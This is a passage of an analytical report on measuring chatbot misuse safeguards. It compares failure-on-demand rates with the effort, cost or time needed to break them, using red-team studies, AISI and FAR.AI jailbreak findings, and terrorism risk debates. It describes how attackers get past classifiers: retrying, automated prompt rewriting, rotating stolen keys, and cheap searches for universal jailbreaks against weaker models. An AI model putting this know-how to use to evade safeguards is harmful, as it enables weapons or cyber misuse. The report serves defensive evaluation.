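Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's responses. They split a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, if 10% of prompts pass a first threshold of severity, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, the final event has a probability of 0.001, but each step only has to find events that occur one time in ten. With as few as 200 evaluations, they obtained estimates for the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But for these two models they measured excessively long responses, using prompts from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into text. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

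In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's approach. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next response, and counted the undesired responses. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, and the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. For harmful content, this count is close to a direct estimate of the hazard rate, because it measures bad responses per conversation without first separating demands from ordinary traffic.

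The method fails for rare harms, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. In the earlier example, where one exchange in a million contained a harmful request and the PFD was 0.001, a harmful response would occur once in a billion exchanges, so a simulation of 1.3 million exchanges would have about a 1 in 770 chance of containing one.

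### What an average PFD hides

Two safeguards can have the same PFD and fail in different ways. Suppose safeguard A has a 0.1% chance of failing on each input. Safeguard B always fails on the same 0.1% of inputs and never fails on the rest.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of passing 3,000 independent demands | 5% | 5% |
| Share of inputs that succeed more than half the time | None | 1 in 1,000 |
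| Chance that an input that worked once works again | 0.1% | 100% |

The failure-free test cannot distinguish them because it uses each input only once. A developer can distinguish them with little extra work by sending every successful input another 20 times.

Real models can resemble B. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat any safeguard. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the original wording got a harmful answer about once in a million tries, and the most effective rewording got one 19% of the time. If the other 24 rewordings never worked, the average over all 26 versions would be 0.007, within the SIL 2 band. Anyone who happened to use the most effective rewording would get a harmful answer after about five tries.

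Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, which would reveal this difference. For thresholds that no query had reached in the test, their forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, compared with 2,000 or more for the log-normal method. A developer could publish this share next to the PFD, especially for harms that need many answers.

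## Do harmful requests stay the same when the safeguard changes?

In the flare system, the pressure rises just as often whether the valve is good or bad. Halving the PFD therefore halves the number of hazardous events. Demands on a chatbot's safeguard come from people, who may respond to a better one by trying more often, giving up, going elsewhere or telling others what still works.

The hazard-rate formula always holds for a past period, because the number of failures equals the number of demands times the share that failed. Its predictions can be wrong, though, if a change to the safeguard also changes the number of demands. Suppose there were 1,000 demands last month and the safeguard failed on 2% of them, giving 20 failures. If the developer halves the PFD, it should expect 10 failures next month only if there are again 1,000 demands. If people keep trying until they have succeeded as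 often as before, there will be 2,000 demands and 20 failures. If the better safeguard deters three demands in ten, there will be 700 demands and 7 failures.

### Trying again after a refusal

The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives someone with a 1% chance per try a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. With a 0.5% chance per try, they would need 200 tries to reach 63%. If an actor is willing to make the extra tries, the only effect of halving the PFD is that they send 100 more prompts. If they always stop after 100 tries, their chance falls to 39%, so the benefit depends on whether people have a fixed limit on tries.

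Repeated attempts can cancel out even a large improvement. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's first such classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Someone who could make 44 independent tries at 4.4% each would again have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from refusals. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public contest in which 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with a protected model, an average of nearly 900 each. The contest had eight questions, and an automated grader told participants how good their answers were. Participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback for the sixth question, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).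 A real attacker has no such grader and may not know when an answer is right.

Attackers can also use software to do the retrying. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Against such a group, a better detector mainly causes more rewriting. The group was evading antivirus software rather than a chatbot's safeguards, but anyone can automate the rewriting of prompts in the same way.

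Account bans limit retrying. Suppose an actor never gives up, but each refused try has a probability b of leading to a permanent ban. Then

chance of success before a ban = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b)

| Chance of a ban per refused try | Success if p = 1% | Success if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% |

Without bans, halving the PFD does not reduce this actor's chance of success. With quick bans, it nearly halves that chance, as the hazard-rate formula predicts, but only if the ban lasts. Anthropic's September report includes a French-speaking hacktivist who rotated stolen access keys, so that the traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic.

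The developer also needs a record of earlier attempts so that it can recognise a new one as part of a series. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review on ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect campaigns in which each request looks harmless on its own.

### Giving up or going elsewhere

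Deterrence helps the developer because the demand rate falls along with the PFD. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that deterrence plays no role in risk assessment for safety systems but is important for security.

There seems to be no published measurement of how many people stop asking a chatbot for harmful help after a refusal. If many do, the PFD could rise while harm falls. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful requests come from casual users, who succeed 0.1% of the time, and 100 come from persistent users, who succeed 10% of the time. That gives an average of 10.9 failures and a PFD of 1.1%. If half the casual requests stop, failures fall to about 10.5 but the PFD rises to 1.9%, because persistent users now make a larger share of the requests.

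A refused user may also try another chatbot, since safeguards differ between developers. Suppose that 100 people try chatbot A first, and everyone refused moves to chatbot B, where half succeed. If A's PFD is 10%, there are 10 successes on A and 45 on B. If A's PFD falls to 1%, there is 1 success on A and 49.5 on B. Successes on A fall by 90%, but the total falls by only 8%, from 55 to 50.5.

The researcher who studied how bird flu adapts to mammals moved this way, from Anthropic's stronger models to its weaker ones. People can also move between routes to the same model. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as its own, and regularly sends identical test prompts to all three to check that they block the same content. As ai.rud.is notes from the August report, closing the other routes makes stealing the model itself comparatively more attractive.

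In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic allows for displacement by assessing two kinds of risk. The first is the risk that its models add to the risk from other developers' models, which can be small even with poor safeguards if refused users can easily get the same help elsewhere. The second is the risk if every developer had similar models and safeguards, so that none offered an easier target.

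### Sharing a jailbreak

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests a day. One safeguard has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on each request. Another stops every request except during the roughly nine hours a year (0.1% of the time) when a universal jailbreak is circulating, when it fails on all of them.

| | Independent failures | Circulating jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| PFD averaged over time | 0.001 | 0.001 |
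| Failures on an ordinary day | 1 | 0 |
| Failures in the nine hours | 0.4 | 365 |
| Failures per year if demand is steady | 365 | 365 |
| Failures per year if requests rise twentyfold in the nine hours | 372 | 7,300 |

With steady demand, the yearly totals are the same. But people who hear about a working jailbreak have a reason to use it while it lasts, so demand is likely to rise just when the PFD is highest. The correct formula for the average is

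average hazard rate = average demand rate × average PFD + covariance

The covariance measures how much the demand rate and the PFD rise and fall together, and is zero if they vary independently. In the last row, the product of the averages gives about 372 failures for both safeguards. For the circulating jailbreak, the covariance adds the remaining 6,900 or so.

Averaging over demands instead of time gives the second safeguard a PFD of 2%, which correctly reflects the year's failures. But the developer could calculate this figure only after the year ended, and it would apply only to another year in which demand rose as much.

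The gap is even wider when the harm requires many answers, as in the earlier campaign example, because only the universal jailbreak is likely to supply them all.

The average also does not show how long each opportunity lasts. It is 0.1% whether a jailbreak is available for one nine-hour period a year or one six-week period every 115 years. Nine hours is enough for a single long session, while six weeks would cover the whole earlier example campaign, including questions that arise only once the work has begun.

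Some jailbreaks are more useful to share than others. In the HackerOne contest, four teams got answers to all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline-universal one. The other two combined several separate jailbreaks, which would be less useful to someone with new questions.

### How often is a universal jailbreak available?

If such jailbreaks appear at a steady rate and the developer fixes each one before the next appears, then

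share of time available = number per year × average days until fixed ÷ 365

Anthropic once forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". If every demand succeeded on those days, the PFD would be 0.1 to 0.2, which is too high even for SIL 1. Anthropic expected the risk to be lower than this availability suggests, because such jailbreaks usually make the model less capable.

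The February report is more encouraging. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. It counts a jailbreak as publicly known if someone could readily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". Companies that search private forums and black markets on Anthropic's behalf had not found any either, though Anthropic acknowledges that they may not have got into the right places. The software developer Simon Willison wrote later in 2026 that Anthropic was still claiming that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos.

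Nine months without a case is limited evidence, because by the calculation used for failure-free tests it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to four a year. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said that it could often fix a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers, but that deeper weaknesses could take weeks to months. If there were four jailbreaks a year and each took ten days to fix, one would be available 11% of the time, which is within the range of the original forecast.

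Anthropic has also taken longer to fix jailbreaks than it had hoped. By February, it had fixed all but the most recent of those reported through its rewards programme and by outside testers. A similar jailbreak that became public might remain usable for as long as these took to fix, although Anthropic would presumably give it higher priority.

Anthropic ranks publicly known jailbreaks as the most salient threat because they require so little of the attacker. Many can already get around the refusals of most AI models without classifiers. On such a model, someone with no jailbreaking skill could search for a jailbreak and use it for months. A public jailbreak raises the PFD to nearly 1 for everyone at once, including the least skilled actors.

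The private alternatives are harder. Someone working alone would have to find a universal jailbreak, and extensive testing has found only a few. Many of these exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one may also block others that nobody has reported. A buyer needs a seller whose other customers will not report the jailbreak for the reward, and risks detection during the purchase. An actor could also misuse a trusted user's exemption or steal the model, but Anthropic considers both unlikely.

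Private jailbreaks may be more worrying than public ones, because a developer can find a public jailbreak by the same search as an attacker, while a private one may go unfixed for as long as its owner is careful. Mowshowitz also observes from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and he doubts that the institute is near the limit of what is possible. A well-funded attacker might therefore find jailbreaks that most of Anthropic's testers miss.

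The best check would be to measure how often people use working jailbreaks in real traffic. In 2025, Anthropic proposed doing this by running slower, more powerful classifiers on the traffic afterwards. By February 2026, it had lowered the method's priority because the results were not actionable enough. Claude's assessments of its own conversations may now provide some of this information.

### Cox's criticism of the formula for terrorism

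Terrorism analysts had a similar dispute about a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that this formula can mislead anyone who uses it to decide what to protect. Threat corresponds to demand rate and vulnerability to PFD, as in the FAIR method. Consequence is the damage from a successful attack.

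One of his objections is that the formula ignores correlations between the factors. Brown and Cox later wrote that these correlations can reverse a ranking. For example, a third safeguard that fails independently on two requests in 1,000 looks twice as bad as the one with the circulating jailbreak. But in a year when demand rises twentyfold during the nine hours, the third safeguard has about 740 failures and the other has 7,300.

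Cox also objects that the numbers are ambiguous. Brown and Cox explain this with an attacker who acts only when the chance of success is high enough. The probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" then depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula omits. In the jailbreak example, the safeguard always fails against someone who waits for a jailbreak, even though it stops every request made on an ordinary day.

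A further objection is that risk scores do not show how to allocate defences. Brown and Cox invent a record of past attacks of two types, by strong and weak attackers:

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Strong | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Weak | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B as with A. In the totals, A appears four times as successful as B only because the strong attackers have mostly used it. A defender who knows only the totals would strengthen the defence against A, and if that pushes attackers towards B, the success rate within each group will roughly double. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by fixing the jailbreak with the highest success rate in its logs, if that rate is high only because of who has been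 using it.

Cox mainly objects to defenders assigning probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents as if they were random events. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. An attacker who knows only this will choose B. An attacker who can first find out whether B will work will switch to A if it won't, which has a 40% chance of happening. Against this second attacker, in their example, a defender who protects only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while one who spreads the same budget over both plans saves 576,000. Jailbreakers can easily do this kind of research because a chatbot immediately answers or refuses each test.

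Better information can also prevent attacks. If the attacker can test both plans and attacks only when one will work, the chance of no attack is 28% (0.7 × 0.4). Convincing evidence that a safeguard works could therefore reduce the demand rate, while evidence of a weak spot would attract people to it.

Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the best result. The August risk report, as summarised on ai.rud.is, contains a simple argument of this kind about attackers who might hijack AI agents that are exempt from the classifiers. If hijacking worked reliably, criminals would already have a strong financial reason to do it, because it would give them free computing for ordinary tasks. No large operation of this kind is known, so hijacking is probably hard.

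### The replies to Cox

Defenders of the formula disagreed. Ezell and colleagues had argued in 2010 that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism is no different from natural hazards or engineered systems. In a letter responding to Brown and Cox, Ezell and Collins said that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. They also objected that toy examples do not prove the proposed methods would work at full scale.

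Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for facts that only the attackers know, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. The letter had also cited a US forecasting system with a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that crude models, based largely on past values, came close to that target but would miss every new conflict. A forecast that next month's harmful requests will resemble this month's may likewise be right most months but fail in the month when a jailbreak spreads.

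Brown and Cox are right that the product can give the wrong answer, but their examples do not show how often it does. The objection about scale also has some merit, because a two-level model needs information about attackers' aims and options that a chatbot developer rarely has.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a middle position. It said that treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence is a "philosophically suitable framework". A function need not be a simple product, so this wording allows the factors to affect one another. The review also cited the warning in Cox's paper that the pitfalls of such tools are sometimes minor but can invalidate the results.

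### What safety engineers already do about dependence

Industrial safety has long dealt with failures that share a cause. Engineers often use a beta factor, β, which is the share of a device's failures that also disable its duplicate. If either of two identical devices is enough to perform the safety function, and the plant tests both at the same time, then approximately

PFD ≈ (λτ)² ÷ 3 + β × λτ ÷ 2

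Suppose the plant duplicates the whole flare function. A single one has a PFD of 0.005, so λτ is 0.01. If failures were independent, the pair would have a PFD of about 0.00003. With a β of 5%, the pair's PFD is about 0.0003, and shared causes account for nearly nine-tenths of it. The setting that switched off both the blocking and the logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a shared cause.

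A beta factor covers devices that fail together, but not demands that increase because the device has failed. For that, an engineer would treat the circulating jailbreak as a separate condition:

hazard rate = (1 − a) × d₀ × q₀ + a × d₁ × q₁

Here a is the share of time when a jailbreak is available, d₀ and q₀ are the demand rate and the PFD at other times, and d₁ and q₁ are their values while it is available. With a = 0.001, d₀ = 1,000 a day, q₀ = 0, d₁ = 20,000 a day and q₁ = 1, the average is 20 failures a day, or 7,300 a year. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD is valid within each condition, but nobody has good estimates of a or d₁.

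### For which actors does the product work?

The hazard-rate formula is more useful if most people who misuse chatbots do not adapt to the safeguard. Published cases may exaggerate how many people adapt, since they are not a representative sample. Someone who asks once out of anger or curiosity, and has never heard of jailbreaks, is much more like the pressure in the drum than like the Russian espionage group.

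The formula also works better over short periods, before people have had time to react. How short the period must be depends on the actor. The September report describes a criminal who found one way into an AI company's systems and tried it on about thirty others within four days.

A developer could measure some of these reactions by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users and comparing the number of harmful answers per user in each half. This would reveal retrying and deterrence, which a comparison of PFDs would miss, but not moves to other companies' chatbots. People in one half could also pass jailbreaks to the other. Replaying old conversations with a new model, as OpenAI does, cannot show any of these reactions, because the users were responding to the old model.

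| Actor | Likely reaction to a lower PFD | Does demand rate × PFD predict the change in harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user who asks once or twice | Gives up | Yes, roughly |
| Persistent user whom the developer bans quickly | Loses access | Yes, roughly |
| Persistent user who can always return | Makes more tries | No, harm may hardly change |
| User who relies on public jailbreaks | Waits for the next one | Only with separate rates for when one is available |
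| Fraudster who can use any chatbot | Moves to a weaker one | For the first developer, but not for the total |
| Skilled group with months to spend | Tests several routes and picks the best | No |

The formula is therefore most reliable for common harms with many casual users and least reliable for weapons development by skilled groups, who may respond to a lower PFD only by switching methods.

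## Would effort, cost or time to break a safeguard be a better measure?

A developer could measure how much work it takes to break a safeguard instead of how often it fails. Makers of burglar-resistant safes already do this. The door of a safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood skilled testers with common tools for 30 minutes of working time, and the rating doesn't depend on how many burglars are in the area.

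### Effort in place of time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted to measure security the way engineers measure reliability. The official ratings of the time graded a system's design and protections, so nobody could tell from a rating how well the system would resist an attack. Reliability engineers measure actual behaviour, for example by the average time between failures. But time is a poor measure of security, because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it.

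They proposed to replace time with the effort that attackers spend, which includes money, hours, skill and experience. Effort also covers preparation that the owner never sees, such as practising on another system, and attacks that take almost no time, such as offering a bribe. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

R(e) = probability that E is greater than e

is the chance that the system withstands an attack of effort e. In the simplest case, every extra hour has the same chance of success, and R(e) = e^(−e/m) (where the first e is the mathematical constant), with m the average effort per breach.

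Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the simplest case, a constant chance of success per hour, would hold. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the chance should fall as they run out of good ones. They also learn from failed attempts, which should make it rise. The two effects might roughly cancel out, but only experiments could show whether they do. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, later ran two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and rewards.

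The simple formula also implies that 1,000 people who each try for an hour are as dangerous as one person who tries for 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether this was reasonable. It may be roughly right for jailbreaks that someone can stumble on and then share, but not for those that take weeks of learning.

Another complication is that some weaknesses allow many more breaches with little extra effort after the first. A universal jailbreak is an example, because nearly all the effort goes into finding it.

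To predict breaches per year, an owner would also need to know how much effort attackers spend per year. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left this out because they thought it more natural to describe security as the ability to withstand a given effort than as an average over everything attackers might do. They noted that engineers treat a nuclear reactor's protection system similarly, since it would be unreasonable to judge the system's reliability by how often the reactor needs it.

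### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use effort to estimate how much harm an AI model adds. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm makes one "attempt", which is close to what this report calls a campaign. The calculation goes as follows:

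1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm.
2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to them. The developer plots the number of requests each person has fulfilled against the hours that person has spent evading the safeguards.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Real bans would interrupt the red-teamers' work, so the developer only tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their hours. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team cannot try.
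4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to larger numbers of requests.
5. Experts estimate a "time-cost curve", which gives a novice's chance of success after a given time. They draw one curve for a novice without the AI model and another for a novice with an unprotected version of it.
6. The developer delays the second curve by the time needed to evade the safeguards.
7. Experts estimate a "willingness to pay" distribution, which describes how long novices will keep trying before they give up.
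8. The developer averages the chance of success over this distribution and converts it into expected harm.

Suppose that a novice needs 60 answers and can use two a day. With an unprotected model, this takes 30 days. If the red-team curve shows that 60 answers also require 60 days of evasion, the novice reaches the same point after 90 days. In general,

chance of success with safeguards after (r ÷ Q + E(r)) days = chance of success without safeguards after r ÷ Q days

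where r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice can use per day, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

The table continues the example with invented figures. The safeguards triple the time needed in every case, and a novice with an unprotected model has almost no chance of success in the first ten days.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with an unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
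|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 9 months | 5% | 2% | 30% | 10% |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.75% |

The last step is

expected harm per year = a × D × average chance of success

where a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from each success. The harm due to the model is the result with safeguards minus the result without AI. (The published formula for the case without AI contains the curve for the unprotected model, which is evidently a misprint.) With 50 attempts a year, the protected model adds 0.325 successes a year, or about one every three years, while the unprotected model would add 2.3.

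The calculation therefore still needs the demand rate, written *a*, and no red-team test can measure it. Clymer and colleagues take *a*, D and the willingness to pay from the judgement of threat-model experts. An analyst who estimates the number of weapons campaigns for a PFD calculation has to ask the same kind of expert the same question.

An analyst can still calculate the safeguards' relative benefit without knowing a or D, because both cancel out. In the example, the safeguards leave 14% of the harm that the unprotected model would add. But this share depends on how long attackers persist. The same safeguards would leave none of the added harm if every novice gave up after a month, and 29% if every novice persisted for nine months.

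Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose a cautious version of each. One assumption is that novices would send the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and another is that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. The method suits slow routes to harm and works poorly where a few answers are enough, so it also depends on the disputed claim that building a biological weapon would take dozens of queries.

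Because new jailbreaks appear after release, the developer keeps the red team working and promises to correct any dangerous trend within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices needed time to finish their projects. However, they assumed that the jailbreak would not change the number or timing of attempts. If news of it attracts more people, as seems likely, the developer has less time.

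### What does a universal jailbreak cost?

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) automatically combined parts of known jailbreaks and tried the combinations on leading models in June and July 2026. They tested each model on 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

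The requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per field. If at least half succeeded, they tried it on 24 more, and if at least half of those succeeded, on the full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one field counted as a universal jailbreak.

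| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

For the two weaker models, the average cost is the amount spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That calculation is impossible when the number is zero, so Timm and colleagues used the 95% rule for failure-free tests: after n combinations without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in n. An attacker should then expect to test at least n ÷ 3 combinations before finding one that works:

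minimum cost ≈ (n ÷ 3) × cost of testing one combination

With n = 1,000, the attacker would have to test about 333 combinations. The report's exact bound is $14,200, or about $43 per combination.

This bound may be too high for a careful attacker. Timm and colleagues estimate costs for one attacker who tests every combination in full and another who first tries each combination on eight requests. Where they found jailbreaks, the quick check cut the cost of the search by a factor of five to eleven, but where they found none, they use the same $14,200 bound for both attackers.

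Even if the bound is correct, it is less than half the $30,000 upper limit for a novice in the example safety case. It also applies only to the kind of search FAR.AI ran, which left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. Those attacks cost more to run but can work better against strong safeguards. Developers search much harder than FAR.AI did. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a chip for AI computing, to look for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is about fifty times FAR.AI's bound.

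A search would cost most people more than FAR.AI's figures suggest. The figures cover the fees for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The group's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that the figures are not a market price. It also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every field. However, the technical report requires success in only one field, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models.

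The results also depend on how cost is defined. Cyberattacks are Grok 4.5's weakest field by average cost, at $24 per jailbreak. A second calculation estimates what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single jailbreak, allowing for near-duplicates among the successes. It puts cyberattacks at $206, the highest of the four fields in which random search found any jailbreaks. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the leaderboard is better evidence of which models are harder to break than of how much breaking them would cost.

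### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how many hours an expert needs to break them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first model. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. By the time of the report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

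The time needed to break a safeguard varies at least as much between topics as between models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of request. An effort figure therefore needs to be tied to a specific kind of harm, as a PFD does.

A measure of effort also needs to include failed searches. Participants spent a total of 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production classifiers and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. The total is a better guide to the average effort per jailbreak than the 30 hours.

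Whether a fortyfold increase matters depends on how long an attacker will keep trying. The next table uses the simple formula from 1993 and treats AISI's two figures as average times, although each comes from a single test.

| Time the expert will spend | Chance of success if the average is 10 minutes | Chance of success if the average is 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 13% |
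| 7 hours | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 40 hours | Almost 100% | 99.7% |

The stronger safeguard stops most experts who give up after an hour, but hardly any who spend a full working week.

### Assuming that the attack happens

Each row of that table fixes the attacker and gives only the chance of success. Physical security has long used this approach. Nuclear sites, for example, prepare for a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers they must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and skills. Analysts assume that such an attack takes place and calculate

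attackers' chance of success = 1 − (chance that guards interrupt them in time × chance that guards then defeat them)

If the two chances are 90% and 80%, the attackers succeed 28% of the time. The analysts do not need to know how often people attack nuclear sites, which would be hard to estimate from so few cases. Leaving out that frequency amounts to setting threat to 1 in the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

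A chatbot developer could report one row of the safety-case example in the same way, by saying that a novice who spends three months has a 1% chance of success with the safeguards and a 10% chance without them. The developer wouldn't need the number of attempts or the distribution of patience, but would still need the experts' time-cost curve. It could avoid needing the curve by reporting only the chance that the novice gets all 60 answers.

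OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a simple version of this approach. In one test, automated attackers converse with the model and adjust their strategy to its replies. For each budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This gives a curve of success against effort, much like R(e). The test covers the model's own refusals without the classifiers that protect it in use, so the curve does not estimate how the whole service would perform.

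A result for a reference attacker is still a PFD, with each campaign counted as one demand, but someone chooses the demand profile instead of estimating it. This avoids having to estimate the share of attackers who have a universal jailbreak, which is unknown and on which the PFD for weapons campaigns depends heavily. The developer can test one attacker who has to search for a jailbreak and another who already has one, and publish both results.

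The disadvantage is that the result depends on the choice of attacker. A company could make its safeguards look strong by choosing a weak attacker, so an outside body should choose instead, as governments do for nuclear sites. That body would also need to revise its description of the attacker often, because a novice with an AI agent that rewrites prompts can try far more prompts than a novice could a few years ago.

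### How do the alternatives compare with PFD?

| Measure | Does it need a demand rate? | Can it be compared across systems? | Does it survive adaptation? | Does it give an absolute risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFD over real demands | No, but it needs the demand profile | Only if the demand profiles match | Poorly | Yes, when multiplied by a demand rate |
| Effort, cost or time to break | No | Yes, if the tests match | Partly, until someone shares a jailbreak | No |
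| Chance of success for a reference attacker | No | Yes, if the attacker and the tests match | Partly, if testers can adapt | No |
| Expected harm from the safety case | Yes, from experts | Only if the expert estimates match | Partly, if testing continues | Yes, but a very uncertain one |

Effort has a clear advantage for comparing systems. FAR.AI could rank four models without knowing anything about their users, whereas comparing the models' PFDs would require that knowledge. But the rankings apply only within one set of tests, since FAR.AI's dollars can't be converted into AISI's hours.

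Effort is also a better measure when people keep trying. If halving the PFD only makes them try twice as often, an effort measure correctly records that their effort has doubled. This advantage disappears once someone publishes a jailbreak, because everyone else then only has to find and copy it. AISI's expert broke the first model in 10 minutes this way. An effort figure is therefore valid only until someone publishes the jailbreaks it is based on or the developer fixes them.

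The effort needed to break one chatbot also doesn't show how well the public is protected. An attacker who can choose among the four models in FAR.AI's test will pay $58 to break the weakest, and would pay the same if the cost of breaking the strongest rose from $14,000 to $1 million. The PFD of a single chatbot has the same weakness. For harms that any capable model could assist, the lowest cost among all available models is more informative than the cost for any particular model.

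Only the PFD and the safety case can give an absolute risk, and both need an estimate of how many people will try. In the safety-case example, reducing the number of attempts, *a*, from 50 a year to 5 cuts the expected harm tenfold, although the safeguards and the red-team results stay the same. A regulator could set a minimum effort instead of estimating *a*. FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard is a step in this direction, because it requires models to resist known jailbreaks and others that an attacker could readily discover. But to choose between a minimum of 10 hours and one of 10,000, the regulator would still need some idea of how many attackers are willing to work for longer than the minimum.
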